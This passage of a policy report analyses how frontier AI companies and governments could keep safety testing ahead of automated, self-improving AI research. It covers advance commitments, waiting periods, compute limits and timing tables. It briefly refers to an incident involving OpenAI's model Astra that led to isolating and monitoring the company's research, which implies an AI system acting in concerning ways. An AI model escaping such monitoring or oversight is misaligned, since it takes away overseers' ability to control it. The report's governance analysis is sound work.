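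Thresholds based on configurations would have a practical advantage over those based on ability, because a company chooses how it uses its models. The company has to test a model to learn whether the model could run a research programme, but it knows in advance when it is about to let a model start training runs without human approval. A rule could require the safeguards to be ready before anyone grants that permission. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose would show whether the company had complied.

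The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has not settled on a standard. On the page for its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, IST acknowledges that there is no consensus on what oversight should look like and says its team will write guidance with developers. When the initiative launched, one supporter, Hamza Chaudhry, predicted that self-improvement would "compress years of AI development into days". If that is even roughly right, only safeguards that are already in place will help.

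Prepared responses would have saved time at both companies in 2026. OpenAI could have started isolating and monitoring its own research in February, when it released its first High model, instead of after the July incident. A rule for estimates close to the threshold could have spared Anthropic most of its 88-day delay.

The obvious objection is that companies can abandon their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause, and quoted earlier commitments by all three to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic had already withdrawn its default commitment in February. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and companies would have to demonstrate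 sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Downes has a point about limits that can move, but the Astra case shows that a company will sometimes keep a commitment even when doing so seriously hurts it. A promise to build safeguards early is also easier to trust than a promise to stop later, because outsiders can check it well before an emergency and keeping it doesn't require a company to give up its best model when that model is most valuable. A law could make both promises binding. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that one of Amodei's principles for legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. That would cover models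 that never reach the public.

### Slowing development to fit the tests

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By 12 August the letter had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

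The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Deseret News wrongly describes the letter as a request to slow down until people can be sure of controlling the models. OpenAI helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Supporters gave different reasons. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued that human delays used to create gaps between models, which gave researchers time to study new abilities and design better tests. Full automation would remove those gaps, so Hammond wanted companies to create them deliberately. Dean Ball, another policy writer, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human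 extinction, and wanted time for interpretability research and independent auditing.

Hammond expected that once companies had closed the research loop, a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 would happen at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. No full test described so far could finish in a day. The forecast goes far beyond the evidence from 2026, but even a much smaller acceleration would leave too little time for a full test.

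Mowshowitz sorts the objections to a pause into three kinds: rivals can't coordinate, the benefits of AI are too great to delay, or AI won't become powerful enough to need one. Some academics hold the last view. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a self-improvement "hype train". METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled is harder to dismiss as marketing, though scepticism about companies' motives is reasonable.

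#### A waiting period

Anthropic adopted a simple form of pacing on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei argued that even this wait would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts to improve the next (quoted in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). He recommended that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

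The effect depends on how fast the loop would otherwise run. If work on each model could begin only once the previous one was available for research, the gaps between models would grow as follows.

| Gap without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% longer | 33% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 3 times as long |
| 1 day | 15 times as long | 61 times as long |

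A fixed wait therefore delays little research at today's pace and a great deal in an intelligence explosion, which makes it well suited to the problem. But these figures are upper limits, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait.

A 14-day wait is long enough to run METR's time-horizon suite, but it leaves no time to respond to the results. A 60-day wait would cover the two months that earlier sections allowed for testing and response together. Even 90 days would not have been enough for the outside review in 2026. A 90-day wait for Anthropic's July models that started on 15 July would have ended on 13 October, 23 days before METR published its review.

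#### Limits on compute and loss

A government could also limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz discusses options from the AI Futures Project that include requiring safety cases and reserving a minimum share of compute for alignment and safety. If a company had to reserve half its compute, and labour and compute mattered equally with σ = 1, its algorithms would improve √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times as fast while people did the research. Once AI did all the research, the rule would halve both the experiments and the number of AI researchers, so the algorithms would improve half as fast.

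A limit on the chips companies can use for capability research would become more effective as automation advanced. But better software would let the remaining chips do more research, so the government would have to keep tightening the limit. Companies could also get around it by describing capability research as safety work.

Pachocki suggested limits based partly on loss. As Kaplan describes it, each company would promise not to pass a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone. A limit based on loss would account for software gains, which a limit on chips misses. However, Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the time to find better training methods.

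#### Who would slow down first?

Anthropic recently postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It used the extra time to move staff to security and monitoring and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This competition is the best objection to pacing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories accepted that no company could afford to stop alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in August that frontier companies were no longer in one. A company should stop on its own if

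Δp × L > G

where Δp is how much stopping reduces the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss the company would suffer in one, and G is what it gives up by stopping. If one company's pause makes it easier for others to pause, Δp is larger. The argument is valid, but executives who think the danger is small, or that a rival would simply take their place, will put Δp close to zero. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, also analyses the choice of whether to start self-improvement while another party faces the same decision, and argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting the outcome.

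Some critics want to go much further. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute called in September for immediate limits on the use of self-improvement (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). The institute supports IST's work on the subject. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

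Lifland's objection is strong if the purpose is to solve alignment. Evaluators need weeks or months to test each generation and respond, and a domestic rule could provide that time for a while. But the delays would add up. With three generations a year, 60-day waits could shorten a company's lead by up to six months.

### How much time each proposal would save

The delays in 2026 give a rough basis for comparison. Suppose a company tests every three months, needs three months to reach a settled judgement, as Anthropic did, and needs two months to respond, about as long as OpenAI took from its finding about Astra until it resumed work in October. With a total wait of W months and a 6x buffer, the schedule works if

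3^((1 + s) × W/12) ≤ 6

which means that the software speed-up, s, can be at most about 19.6/W − 1. The reduced times in the table are illustrative.

| Approach | Interval | Test and judgement | Response | Total wait | Highest workable s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly calendar | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 8 months | 1.4 |
| Continuous tracking | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 6 months | 2.3 |
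| Embedded assessors | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months | 2.3 |
| Advance commitments | 3 months | 3 months | 2 weeks | 6.5 months | 2.0 |
| Those three changes together | 1 month | 1 month | 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 6.8 |
| Pacing that holds s at 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 8 months | Works while the limit holds |

If the overall pace of progress doubled (s = 3), tracking, assessors and advance commitments would each be insufficient alone, but together they would leave time to spare. The combination would fail at a little under four times the old pace. The quarterly calendar would also work at s = 3 with a larger buffer of about 19x, but the company would then have to prepare its safeguards for much weaker models.

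Pacing is the only one of the four proposals that makes a given buffer last longer. It depends on two of the others, because a company can't keep to a limit on progress it doesn't measure, and its competitors would want assessors to confirm its compliance before slowing down too.
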